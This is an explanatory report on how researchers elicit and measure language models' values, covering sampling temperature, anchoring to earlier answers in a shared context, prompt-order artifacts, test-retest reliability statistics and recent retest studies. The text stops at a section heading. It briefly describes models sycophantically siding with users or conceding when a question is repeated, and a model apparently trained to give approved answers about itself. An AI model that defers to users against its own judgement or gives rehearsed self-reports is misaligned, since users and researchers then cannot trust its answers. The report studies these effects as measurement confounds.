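# Separating stability from agreement when eliciting a language model's values

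## What a repeated answer to a value question can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People now use them for advice and help with decisions, so researchers want to know what the models favour, and they usually find out by asking. A value question is about what is good, right or preferable, and it has no answer that anyone can check as a fact. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) deals with this difficulty, applying to language models the methods economists use to judge survey answers about preferences. Researchers have to look for other signs that an answer means something, and the easiest to collect is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

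In a scenario adapted from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), honesty conflicts with kindness. Someone's close friend has spent months on a mediocre creative project and asks for an honest opinion. Suppose a researcher asks a model twenty times which value should take priority, with honesty as option A and kindness as option B. The model answers "honesty" nineteen times and "kindness" once.

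Several groups would read that tally as a fact about the model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, note that developers publish detailed specifications of the values and personality they intend a model to have, and that safety researchers want to measure how likely a model is to make risky or harmful choices. People who study model welfare (whether an AI system has interests that deserve moral weight) also use stated preferences. Anthropic's welfare assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview included automated interviews, task preferences and an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research.

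A model that repeatedly chooses honesty over kindness may value honesty more in cases like this one. But it could also be repeating its first answer, or picking option A regardless of what option A is.

### How a model produces an answer

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the model assigns 95% to "honesty" and 5% to "kindness", the expected result is 19 "honesty" answers out of 20, and sampling is enough to explain the one different answer.

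Temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model gives each token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. With two options, halving T squares the odds, so 19 to 1 (95%) becomes 361 to 1 (99.7%). Doubling T takes the square root of the odds, which lowers 95% to about 81%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so a model that favors "honesty" by 51% to 49% would give that answer twenty times out of twenty.

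A perfect consistency score at temperature zero gives almost no information about how strong a preference is. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) gives this as a reason for sampling at a temperature of 1.0, since its repeated items would have matched by construction at zero. Lin's review of psychological research on language models, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), adds that the settings with the most repeatable answers may be the least representative of ordinary use.

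Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round off as they add, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small can decide the answer. This is one reason *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends retesting even at temperature zero.

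Researchers often cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. According to a table that a user compiled on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which moves the randomness into those steps. Once the reasoning favors one answer, the final word may be close to certain. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) measures a model's probabilities for an honest and a deceptive option both straight after the scenario and after the model has deliberated.

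How stable a model's values appear depends on whether one counts changes in individual answers or in the overall share of answers each value receives. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ran two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five times per query at the low temperature of 0.2. On a subjective task, more than half of the queries drew inconsistent answers, though the task was choosing emojis, which is quite different from making ethical judgments. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared how often four models chose each value at three temperatures and found almost no difference. The two results are compatible because individual answers can change between runs while the overall shares stay about the same.

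Asking a model the same question twenty times gives only a rough estimate of how likely it is to give a particular answer. If it gives that answer nineteen times, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying probability runs from about 75% to 99.9%. This interval assumes that the draws are independent, which is true only if the model's earlier answers are not in its context.

### What the model can see

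By default, a model keeps no memory between separate calls. Anything from the conversation that is to affect the answer must be in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can look back on as it writes. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who send requests to Claude, explains that the caller's software normally resends the entire conversation with each new question. (In a newer option, still in beta, the server stores the conversation. The model still has the earlier turns to work from.)

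A fresh context is a new conversation that contains none of the model's earlier answers. In a shared context, the earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation. Asking twenty questions in fresh contexts gives twenty separate draws, but in a shared context only the first answer is produced without earlier answers present. Twenty answers from a shared context are therefore a much weaker basis for saying that the model "keeps choosing" honesty.

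The caller supplies the conversation history and can also invent it. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. So a researcher can insert a reply of "kindness" that the model never gave, ask the question again, and check whether the next answer matches the inserted one.

The system prompt also influences the answer, which is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the question. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes it as a way to give Claude context and instructions, such as a goal or a role. The experiments in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) keep a user's request fixed and change only which of two values, such as honesty and wellbeing, the system prompt ranks higher. So when a model gives the same answer in nineteen of twenty runs, the result describes the model together with its system prompt.

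The other is post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative outputs, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. If raters liked candid answers, the model will tend to give them.

### Three explanations for nineteen out of twenty

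A settled disposition is a tendency to make the same choice across wordings, formats and contexts, even when the model can't see its earlier answers. This standard is demanding but has precedent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) assume that consistency is necessary for having a value, and they look for it across paraphrases, related questions, formats and languages.

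An anchored habit is a repeated answer that persists because the first one is visible, so the model would have repeated a different answer if it had given that one first. A model that answers "honesty" twenty times in one conversation does not have an anchored habit if its later answers would have been "honesty" whatever it had answered first.

A prompt artifact is an answer caused by features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the question, such as the order of the options. Meyer and colleagues point out that these features alone can make answers systematic, even when the answers don't reflect a trait of the model. Lin cites an experiment in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences.

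Any of these can produce the researcher's tally, so the tally does little to distinguish them. If a model with a settled disposition picks honesty 95% of the time, the chance that it does so exactly nineteen times out of twenty is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. A model with no preference might choose its first answer by coin toss and then match it 95% of the time. If the coin lands on honesty, the chance of exactly nineteen is 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸, which is also about 38%. The chance is the same for a model that picks option A 95% of the time, because honesty was option A.

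The explanations come apart only when the researcher changes the conditions. For these idealised models, the predictions are as follows.

| Explanation | Same question, fresh context each time | Same question, after a visible earlier answer of "kindness" | Options swapped, fresh context each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled disposition | Honesty, about 95% | Honesty, about 95% | Honesty, about 95% |
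| Anchored habit | Honesty, about 50% | Kindness, about 95% | Honesty, about 50% |
| Prompt artifact | Honesty, about 95% | Honesty, about 95% | Kindness, about 95% |

Asking questions in fresh contexts shows whether the model was anchored to its earlier answers, but an artifact of the prompt's layout will still look like a disposition. If the researcher asked all twenty questions in fresh contexts from the start, anchoring is already ruled out, but the researcher still needs to check whether the layout produced the answers.

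Swapping the order of the options tests only for order effects. A model might pass and still be choosing an option because it says "honesty", when it would have rejected the same option described as "bluntness". Rewording the question can test for this, but the new wording may ask a different question. "Which should win?" and "What would you tell your friend?" are similar, but a thoughtful person could answer them differently, so a changed answer does not by itself prove an artifact.

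The explanations can also combine. Lin observes that if superficial features of the prompt drove the first reply, the consistency that follows may be a product of text generation alone. If the model picks honesty because it is option A, and the researcher then swaps the options within the same conversation, the model may well answer "honesty" again because its earlier answer is still in the context. The swap would then fail to reveal that the option's position determined the first answer. The rewording test therefore needs fresh contexts. A shared context does not always favour repetition, however. Lin adds that in long conversations recent turns can overshadow older ones, and the model may contradict itself.

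Real models will rarely be as clear-cut as the ones in the table. A model might favour honesty 70% of the time in fresh contexts and 95% of the time when the context includes an earlier answer of "honesty". The own-answer effect is the change in a model's answer caused by showing it an earlier answer as its own. Here it would be 25 percentage points, on top of a real but moderate preference. This effect isn't necessarily a defect, since someone who has just received one piece of advice may reasonably expect the next reply to fit with it. It becomes a problem when a researcher counts the second answer as independent evidence.

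A model may repeat an answer because it was trained to give it. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessment of one Claude model, judges that the model seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Even a trained answer meets the definition of a settled disposition if the model gives it in every context and however the question is worded. Whether the model also holds it as a value is a separate and harder question.

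### What "agreement" means

In the literature, "agreement" refers to several different things, so a finding about one can be mistaken for evidence about another.

In test-retest work, agreement means that two answers match. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) repeated some of its scenarios with each model after three to four weeks and calculated the share of choices that stayed the same. It also notes that choices can repeat at a high rate and still be sensitive to how the scenario is framed, which is the pattern a prompt artifact would produce.

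Agreeing on a questionnaire means endorsing a statement, for instance by marking "agree" next to "Honesty matters more than kindness". Some models endorse almost any statement, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. Lin cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A model with this tendency would give nearly the same answers each time it was asked.

A model can also favor its own earlier text. *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to profile models' values, found that every model eligible for the comparison preferred the answer it had generated.

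A model may also repeat an answer because it is siding with the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophantic agreement as a tendency to overly affirm a user's stated beliefs or preferences. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns against treating even this as one phenomenon, since a model may go along with a user sometimes out of deference to authority and sometimes to avoid conflict. On factual questions, researchers can separate sycophancy from being right. In a worked example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user says that 18 − 12 is 6, the model also answers 6, and this is labeled genuine agreement because the sum is correct. Researchers can't make that check on a value question. Repeating a question can also influence the answer, because a user who asks the same thing again in one conversation may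 seem to be objecting to the last reply. The single "kindness" among the twenty could therefore be a concession.

From here on, "agreement" means an observed match between two answers, whatever caused it. This report uses "endorsement" for agreeing with a statement and "sycophancy" for siding with the user. Agreement also differs from reliability, which in statistics is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. In the honesty example, 171 of the 190 possible pairs of the twenty answers match, so agreement is 90% under any of the three explanations.

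## Agreement, reliability and stability in test-retest measurement

Survey researchers faced this problem long before anyone asked a language model about its values. In a test-retest design, they ask the same respondents the same question twice and then try to explain why the answers match or differ. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, examined retests from the 1970s in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Researchers want to know both how much error a question produces and how much people have really changed, but the data mix the two. Studies of language models have borrowed the statistics from this work, along with assumptions that don't always hold for models.

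### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the simplest account of measurement error, splits every observed score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the score the researcher records. T, the true score, is the average a respondent would reach over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement. E, the error, is X minus T on a single occasion. In the earlier honesty question, suppose "honesty" scores 1 and "kindness" scores 0. If the model has a 95% chance of choosing honesty, T is 0.95, so E is +0.05 when the model answers "honesty" and −0.95 when it answers "kindness".

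Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Nobody can observe T, but a second measurement gets around that. Write the two scores as X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, and assume that the errors have the same variance and are unrelated to T and to each other. T is then all that the two scores have in common, so their covariance is Var(T). Dividing by the variance of X gives their correlation:

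r = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the true scores have a variance of 8 and the errors a variance of 2, r is 0.80. A test-retest correlation therefore estimates reliability if the assumptions about the errors hold and the true scores did not change between the two tests.

Low reliability also makes correlations look weaker than they are. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* explains the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 result that error weakens the correlation between any two measures. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a model's stated values and its behaviour really correlate at 0.60, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. A researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.38, and might conclude that the model rarely acts on what it states.

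The term "true score" is misleading. If the model picks honesty 95% of the time only because honesty is option A, its true score is still 0.95, because repeating the same prompt never averages the order effect away. Smith and Stephenson use a stricter definition, which assumes that each respondent has a correct answer and counts every departure from it as error, even one that recurs. In their notation the observed score is c + (1 + d)x + u, where x is the correct score, c is a constant shift, d is a distortion that grows with the score, and u is random error. If c and d are the same on both occasions, a retest can detect only u.

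This has an awkward consequence for prompt artifacts. Imagine that a model answers many questions in a fixed layout. Suppose 30% of the variance in its scores comes from the values at issue, 50% from the layout and 20% from random sampling. A retest with the same layout gives a correlation of 0.80, and most of that 0.80 is layout. If reliability is the share of variance that comes from real differences, the correct figure is 0.30. The researcher could discover this only by changing the layout between the two occasions. (Generalisability theory, which the section on question formats explains, divides the variance among several such sources at once.)

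### Four measures of a match

The share of answers that match is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how many would match by chance. Suppose a model answers "support" or "oppose" to 200 policy statements on two occasions. It supports 185 of them both times, opposes 5 both times and changes its answer on the other 10, five in each direction. Agreement is 190 out of 200, or 95%. But the model answered "support" 95% of the time on each occasion, and two unrelated sets of answers with the same rate of support would match on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the statements on average.

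Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

If the model had supported half the statements on each occasion, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. Despite the lower figure, the model may have views and support nearly every statement because nearly all of them are unobjectionable. But only 15 of the 200 statements drew an "oppose" on either occasion, so the retest provides little evidence that the model's answers depend on what the statements propose. Because it rarely opposes anything, a strongly acquiescent model can reach almost perfect agreement and still have a kappa near zero.

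Kappa is not useful for a single question, because its chance correction needs a set of questions that a respondent could be expected to answer differently from one another. The twenty answers about honesty and kindness have 90% agreement between pairs, but the expected agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. If the model had answered "honesty" all twenty times, the formula would give zero divided by zero.

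For answers on a rating scale, researchers usually report Pearson's r or an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Pearson's r measures how closely the second set of scores follows a straight line drawn from the first, whatever the height or slope of the line. The ICC is a family of ratios that compare the variance between the things measured with the variance between repeated measurements of the same thing. One common version, ICC(3,1), is

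(MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) MS_E)

where k is the number of administrations, MS_R is the mean square between items and MS_E is the mean square of what remains after removing differences between items and between administrations. Because it removes differences between administrations, this version measures consistency and ignores a shift that affects every score equally. An absolute-agreement version puts that shift back into the denominator. Five items on a seven-point scale are enough to show the differences.

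| First test | Retest | Exact matches | Pearson's r | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 60% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

In the top row, every score rises by one point, so no answers match, but r is still 1. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the items ask how acceptable various lies are, a model that moves up a point on all of them has become more permissive, and a researcher who reports only r will miss the change.

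In each of the other two rows, two scores change by one point. The correlation falls from 0.90 to −0.25 because the scores in the bottom row have almost no spread. A model that rates nearly every value 4 or 5 can get a very low correlation while hardly changing its answers. Such a model has either no strong priorities or a strong tendency to answer near the middle of the scale, and we can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

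### Separating error from change

None of these measures distinguishes a real change in someone's answer from a measurement error. Smith and Stephenson give an example with a yes-or-no question. If 10% of people change their minds between two interviews, and 10% of answers in each interview are recorded wrongly at random, then 24.4% of answers would appear to change. The researcher would misclassify 18% of people, most of them as having changed their minds when they had not.

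If 24.4% of answers change between two occasions, the cause could be a 14.2% error rate on each occasion with no real change, or 24.4% of people really changing their minds with no errors. Answers from only two occasions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The sociologist David Heise published a way out in 1969, which was to measure three times. Let ρ be the reliability, the same on all three occasions, or waves. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between true scores at waves 1 and 2, which is the stability over that interval, and define s₂₃ and s₁₃ in the same way. If errors are unrelated to one another and to the true scores, each observed correlation is the stability shrunk by the reliability:

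r₁₂ = ρs₁₂,  r₂₃ = ρs₂₃,  r₁₃ = ρs₁₃

That leaves three equations and four unknowns. Heise closed the gap by assuming that wave 1 affects wave 3 only through wave 2, which makes s₁₃ equal to s₁₂ × s₂₃. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third then cancels the stabilities:

r₁₂r₂₃ / r₁₃ = ρ²s₁₂s₂₃ / (ρs₁₂s₂₃) = ρ

Dividing r₁₃ by this reliability gives the stability from wave 1 to wave 3:

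s₁₃ = r₁₃² / (r₁₂r₂₃)

Suppose a measure is given in three waves, and the correlation is 0.72 between neighbouring waves and 0.648 between the first and the last. Reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.80. Stability is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 over one interval and 0.648² / 0.72² = 0.81 over both. With only the first two waves, a researcher could not tell whether the measure had a reliability of 0.72 and people had not changed, or the measure was perfectly reliable and people had changed a good deal. The third wave makes it possible to separate error from change, because error lowers every correlation by the same factor however far apart the waves are, while real change accumulates over time.

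Heise's method depends on three assumptions. First, reliability must be equal at all three waves, which fails if, for example, respondents understand the questions better the second time. Valera's *Two path analytic models of test-retest reliability examples from social psychology* illustrates the method alongside a variant that Wiley and Wiley published in 1970, which holds the error variance constant instead. Second, true scores must not be pulled back towards an earlier position, as they are when someone wavers at wave 2 and returns to an old conviction at wave 3. Third, errors at different waves must be uncorrelated, which is the assumption that fails most easily when a respondent can see or remember an earlier answer.

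### Answers with no opinion behind them

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), published five years before Heise's article, the political scientist Philip Converse described a pattern in survey data that looked like measurement error with almost no change in opinion. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered at random. Converse estimated from congressional votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

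The correlation between the first and third interviews was about as high as the correlation between neighbouring ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, four years should have produced more change than two. Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model in which some people hold a firm opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes. The model almost perfectly fitted one abstract question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. The other questions departed from it modestly, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their opinions.

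Heise's formulas lead to the same interpretation. If answers divide evenly between two sides, 13 matches in 20 correspond to a correlation of 0.30. If all three correlations are 0.30, the reliability is 0.30 and the stability is 1. But this doesn't establish that most people had no opinion. The correlation is 0.30 if 30% of respondents always give the same answer and 70% answer at random, but also if every respondent has a real leaning and expresses it 77% of the time. Pierce and Rose, in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), rejected Converse's conclusion partly on these grounds, arguing that a person can hold an attitude and still vary in how they express it.

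A consistent record also doesn't prove that a respondent has an opinion. A quarter of coin-tossers will give the same answer three times in a row. In the version with 30% firm respondents and 70% coin-tossers, 47.5% of people would be consistent all three times, and more than a third of those would have been guessing. Converse also noted that nobody could pick the guessers out of the consistent group.

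The two versions are much easier to tell apart with a language model, because a researcher can ask it each question fifty times in fresh contexts. Survey researchers could never do this with people, who remember being asked. If the model has firm answers to some questions and none to the others, its answers will be nearly unanimous on the first group and split about evenly on the second. If it has a moderate leaning on every question, the share of answers that agree with the majority will cluster around the same value, between an even split and unanimity.

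Converse also found that answers to the standard question on an issue were far more stable among people who had brought up that issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. He concluded that the same question can be reliable for some people and unreliable for others. The textbook *Psychometric Methods* (2017) says that, in general, reliability is a property of scores, not of the test that produced them. A questionnaire validated on thousands of people may therefore be unreliable when a model fills it in.

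### Memory and correlated errors

People who take a test twice may repeat an answer because they remember giving it. Smith and Stephenson point out that they may repeat it to be consistent, even when they have changed their minds or know the first answer was wrong. This hides real change and makes the errors at the two interviews correlate. The first interview may also make people less anxious at the second, or prompt them to think about an issue they had ignored.

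The usual way to reduce the effect of remembered answers is to wait before retesting. According to the literature that Smith and Stephenson review, this effect is usually trivial after several weeks. However, a longer gap also gives people more time to change.

In a shared context there is no such fading, since the earlier answers are on the page in front of the model. To see what this does to Heise's method, let c₁₂ be the correlation between the errors at waves 1 and 2. The first equation becomes

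r₁₂ = ρs₁₂ + (1 − ρ)c₁₂

and the other two change in the same way. Take the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.80 and a stability of 0.81, and let the errors at every pair of waves correlate at 0.5. The observed correlations rise to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.748. Heise's formulas now return a reliability of 0.90 and a stability of 0.83, so part of the error has turned into apparent reliability.

An anchored habit produces a much worse result. Suppose a model has no preferences on a set of questions. It answers each one at random the first time, then imperfectly copies its previous answer each time after that, so that neighbouring waves correlate at 0.9 and the first and third at 0.81. The formulas give a reliability of 1.00 and a stability of 0.81, which a researcher would read as a flawless measurement of values that change slowly.

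If the model instead copies its first answer at both later waves, r₁₂ and r₁₃ are 0.9 and r₂₃ is 0.81. The estimated stability is then 1.11, which is impossible, so the researcher can at least tell that an assumption has failed. The researcher cannot tell this when each answer copies the previous one. More waves in the same conversation would not help, because a chain of copies has the same structure that Heise's method attributes to a slowly changing true score. The researcher has to remove the earlier answers or replace them with different ones, which is how experiments measure the own-answer effect.

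### When the respondent is a model

A fresh context removes the memory of earlier answers, which makes Heise's problem easier. A researcher can ask a model the same questions twice within an hour, in separate conversations, and use the correlation between the two sets of answers as the reliability. This wouldn't work with people, because they would remember their answers. If the correlation is 0.80 within the hour and 0.72 after a month, stability over the month is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. The researcher doesn't need a third wave or an assumption about how change accumulates, but must still vary the layout of the questions, or its effects will be counted as part of the 0.80.

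"Stability over time" has a less obvious meaning for a model than for a person. A person has new experiences between interviews, but a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed between calls. A retest of the same version in a fresh context therefore has no real change to detect, whether it comes after a minute or a month. Any change must come from outside, when a provider replaces the model behind a name, alters the software that serves it or adds hidden instructions, so retests weeks apart are partly tests for silent updates. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, for example, lists the identifiers it used to call eight models, and only the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 contains a release date. The others could in principle have pointed to something slightly different later.

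Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random error, so a model's answers to an identical prompt nearly always agree. High retest agreement at that setting shows that the software works as intended, but it is little evidence about how strong the model's preferences are.

A human test-retest correlation is usually computed across many people on one scale, and it is high when people who scored above others the first time do so again. A single model is one respondent, so there is no variance between respondents to measure. Researchers who want a coefficient for one model instead compute it across items, by correlating the model's first answer to each question with its second. This coefficient is high when the questions that received high scores the first time receive them again.

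A high test-retest correlation is much easier to get across one model's answers to many items than across many models' answers to one item, because items differ greatly in how strongly models endorse them. Almost any model will endorse "Fairness matters" and reject "I enjoy hurting people" every time. Suppose differences between items that all models share have a variance of 3.0, each model's own departures from that common pattern have a variance of 0.2, and random error has a variance of 0.3. Across items, a model's answers correlate with its own retest at 3.2 / 3.5, or 0.91, and with a different model's answers at 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.86. When the same answers are compared across many models for a single item, which is the analogue of the human coefficient, the test-retest correlation is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.40.

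### Stable rankings of people and stable rankings of values

Psychologists who study values over a lifetime have long distinguished two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their order on a single value, such as whether Jack still values tradition more than Jane does. Ipsative stability is the degree to which one person's values keep their order, such as whether Jack still values tradition more than kindness. Either can exist without the other. If tradition became much more important to everyone by the same amount, people's ranking on tradition would stay the same, but each person's own ordering of values could change.

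Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to language models in *Stick to your Role!*, which they describe as the first study of value stability in these models. They tested 21 models, including GPT-3.5 and members of the Llama 2 and Mixtral families. Each model first held a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with another copy of itself playing a human user. It then answered a 40-item questionnaire that scores ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers asked each item in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. They correlated the results between conversation topics, so they measured stability across contexts, not over time.

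One study measured rank-order stability within a single model by telling it to play many characters, 60 from Tolkien's fiction in one set and 50 real people in another. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached an average correlation of only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. When it played no particular character, its ordering of the ten values was much more stable, with an ipsative correlation of 0.84. Some other models did far worse, with the base version of Llama-2-70b reaching 0.17.

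For comparison, the researchers took figures from two long-term studies of people. Rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, and ipsative stability was 0.66 and 0.59 over the same periods. The comparison favors the models, as Kovač and colleagues acknowledge, because the people had years to change, while the models had only a conversation about chess. A model that scores below the human figure is therefore clearly unstable, but Mixtral's score of 0.84 doesn't show that its values were steadier than a person's.

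As the chat grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability across the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its ipsative stability, which measures the ordering of values within each character, hardly changed. Gandalf and the villains were converging on the same profile, and a researcher who measured only ipsative stability would have missed it.

These models are long out of date, so their scores should not be read as estimates for current ones. The distinction still matters when reading newer studies. A coefficient computed across items for one model is similar to ipsative stability. It shows that the model orders the items the same way each time, but not that the ordering is specific to that model.

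### Retests of recent models

Shao, Tao and colleagues (September 2026) reported a large set of same-period repeats in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with a total of 157 items. The items cover personality, moral foundations, utilitarian judgement, social dominance and sadistic impulses, so many of them are value questions. Each model completed all seven questionnaires five times in English and five times in Chinese. The researchers sent each item as a separate request in a fresh context, at the provider's default temperature.

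For each model and language, Pearson's r was computed across items for all ten pairs of runs and averaged, and ICC(3,1), the consistency version, was computed across the five runs. Both coefficients were high for most models. The two GPT-5.4 versions were among the most stable. Kimi-K2 was less stable, though its coefficients were still substantial. The context was fresh every time, which rules out anchoring on earlier answers.

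The coefficients are computed across items, which is an easy test, but Shao and colleagues also ran a harder one. They trained classifiers on four of the runs and had them identify which model produced each profile in the fifth. Using only the scored answers, the classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The best reached 73% to 78% when trained on one language and tested on the other. So the repeated answers contain something specific to each model that survives translation. This could include how each model uses a numbered scale, because the response options stayed the same throughout.

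Their treatment of refusals probably makes the models look steadier than they are. When a model declined an item or gave an unusable reply, the software asked again, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. A model that declined half the time would fail all five attempts only about 3% of the time, so the data would not show most of its wavering. Even so, 13% of items ended without an answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The ICC uses only items with a valid answer in all five runs, so for DeepSeek it describes the questions the model was most willing to answer.

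In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models to find out what their answers have in common. They used a temperature of 1.0 and sent one item per request. A few items happened to appear more than once, which allowed a check on repeatability. Three appeared twice with exactly the same prompt, giving 139 usable pairs of answers. The two answers matched in 70.5% of pairs, and the correlation was 0.55.

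The 0.55 is much closer to the kind of coefficient used for humans, because the researchers standardised the scores within each item before pooling the pairs. This removes the differences between items and leaves the differences between models. A modest 0.55 is compatible with the high across-item coefficients that Shao and colleagues found. But there are only three items, and because they come from two anxiety questionnaires, neither figure measures how repeatable answers about values are.

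Plisiecki and colleagues report a far higher correlation, 0.915, for 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale. They averaged each model's answers over the 35 items and correlated the averages across the 50 models. Averaging cancels random error. If all 35 items measured one thing and each had a reliability of just 0.24, the Spearman-Brown formula, nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), would give their average a reliability of about 0.92. So a model's overall score can be highly repeatable even if its answers to individual questions are not. Most of the 35 items probably come from a questionnaire about mental imagery and inner speech, given in two nearly identical copies, so this figure isn't about values either.

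*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (April 2026) reports the retest most directly concerned with values. It gave eight models scenarios that required a choice between two of ten values, such as security and self-direction, at temperature zero. When it repeated a subset of the scenarios three to four weeks later, between 91.7% and 98.6% of choices were the same, depending on the model. The study doesn't correct these figures for chance agreement. If a model picked options A and B about equally often, they would correspond to a kappa of 0.83 to 0.97.

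The study compares this result with a test of framing. The prompt specified a conflict and its circumstances, and the model wrote a story to match before choosing. It did this five times for each conflict. All five choices were the same in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, and the study concludes that instability comes mainly from the story rather than random noise.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because five choices have more chances to differ than two. A set of five that isn't unanimous must split either four to one, in which case six of its ten pairs match, or three to two, in which case four match. The average agreement between two stories was therefore between 74% and 83% for the least consistent model, and between 82% and 88% for the most consistent one. These are the figures to compare with 91.7% and 98.6%, and they still show a gap, though a much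 smaller one.

The study also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every set, and takes this "100% majority consistency" as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But with only two options, at least three of five choices must always agree, so random choices would also score 100%.

The gap of three to four weeks between test and retest is hard to reconcile with the study's dates for two of its models. The study first used Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on 9 and 10 April 2026, and it describes its results as a snapshot that ended on 10 April. For the other models, a changed choice might come from an update, or from small rounding differences that led the model to write a different story before it chose. The study doesn't report a same-day repeat, which would have shown how many choices change without an update.

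## Answers produced by the wording and layout of the question

To detect a prompt artifact, researchers change one irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options, and keep the rest the same, because repeating the prompt word for word can't reveal the artifact. Using every version equally often is called counterbalancing.

Suppose a model asked to choose between honesty and kindness always picks the option listed first. A researcher asks it twenty times in each order, each time in a fresh context. The model answers "honesty" all twenty times when honesty is listed first and "kindness" all twenty times when kindness is. Its answers agree 100% of the time within each order but never across the two orders, and it chooses honesty in 50% of all answers.

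| Model | "Honesty" when it comes first | "Honesty" when it comes second | Average | Gap between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers honesty | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0 points |
| Always picks the first option | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 100 points |
| Has no preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 points |
| Leans towards honesty and towards the first option | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 50 points |

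When a model is asked to choose between two values in both orders, the average of the two results estimates its preference, and the gap between them estimates the effect of position. A researcher who reports only the average can't tell a model that ignores the content from one that finds the two values equally important.

### Position and answer labels

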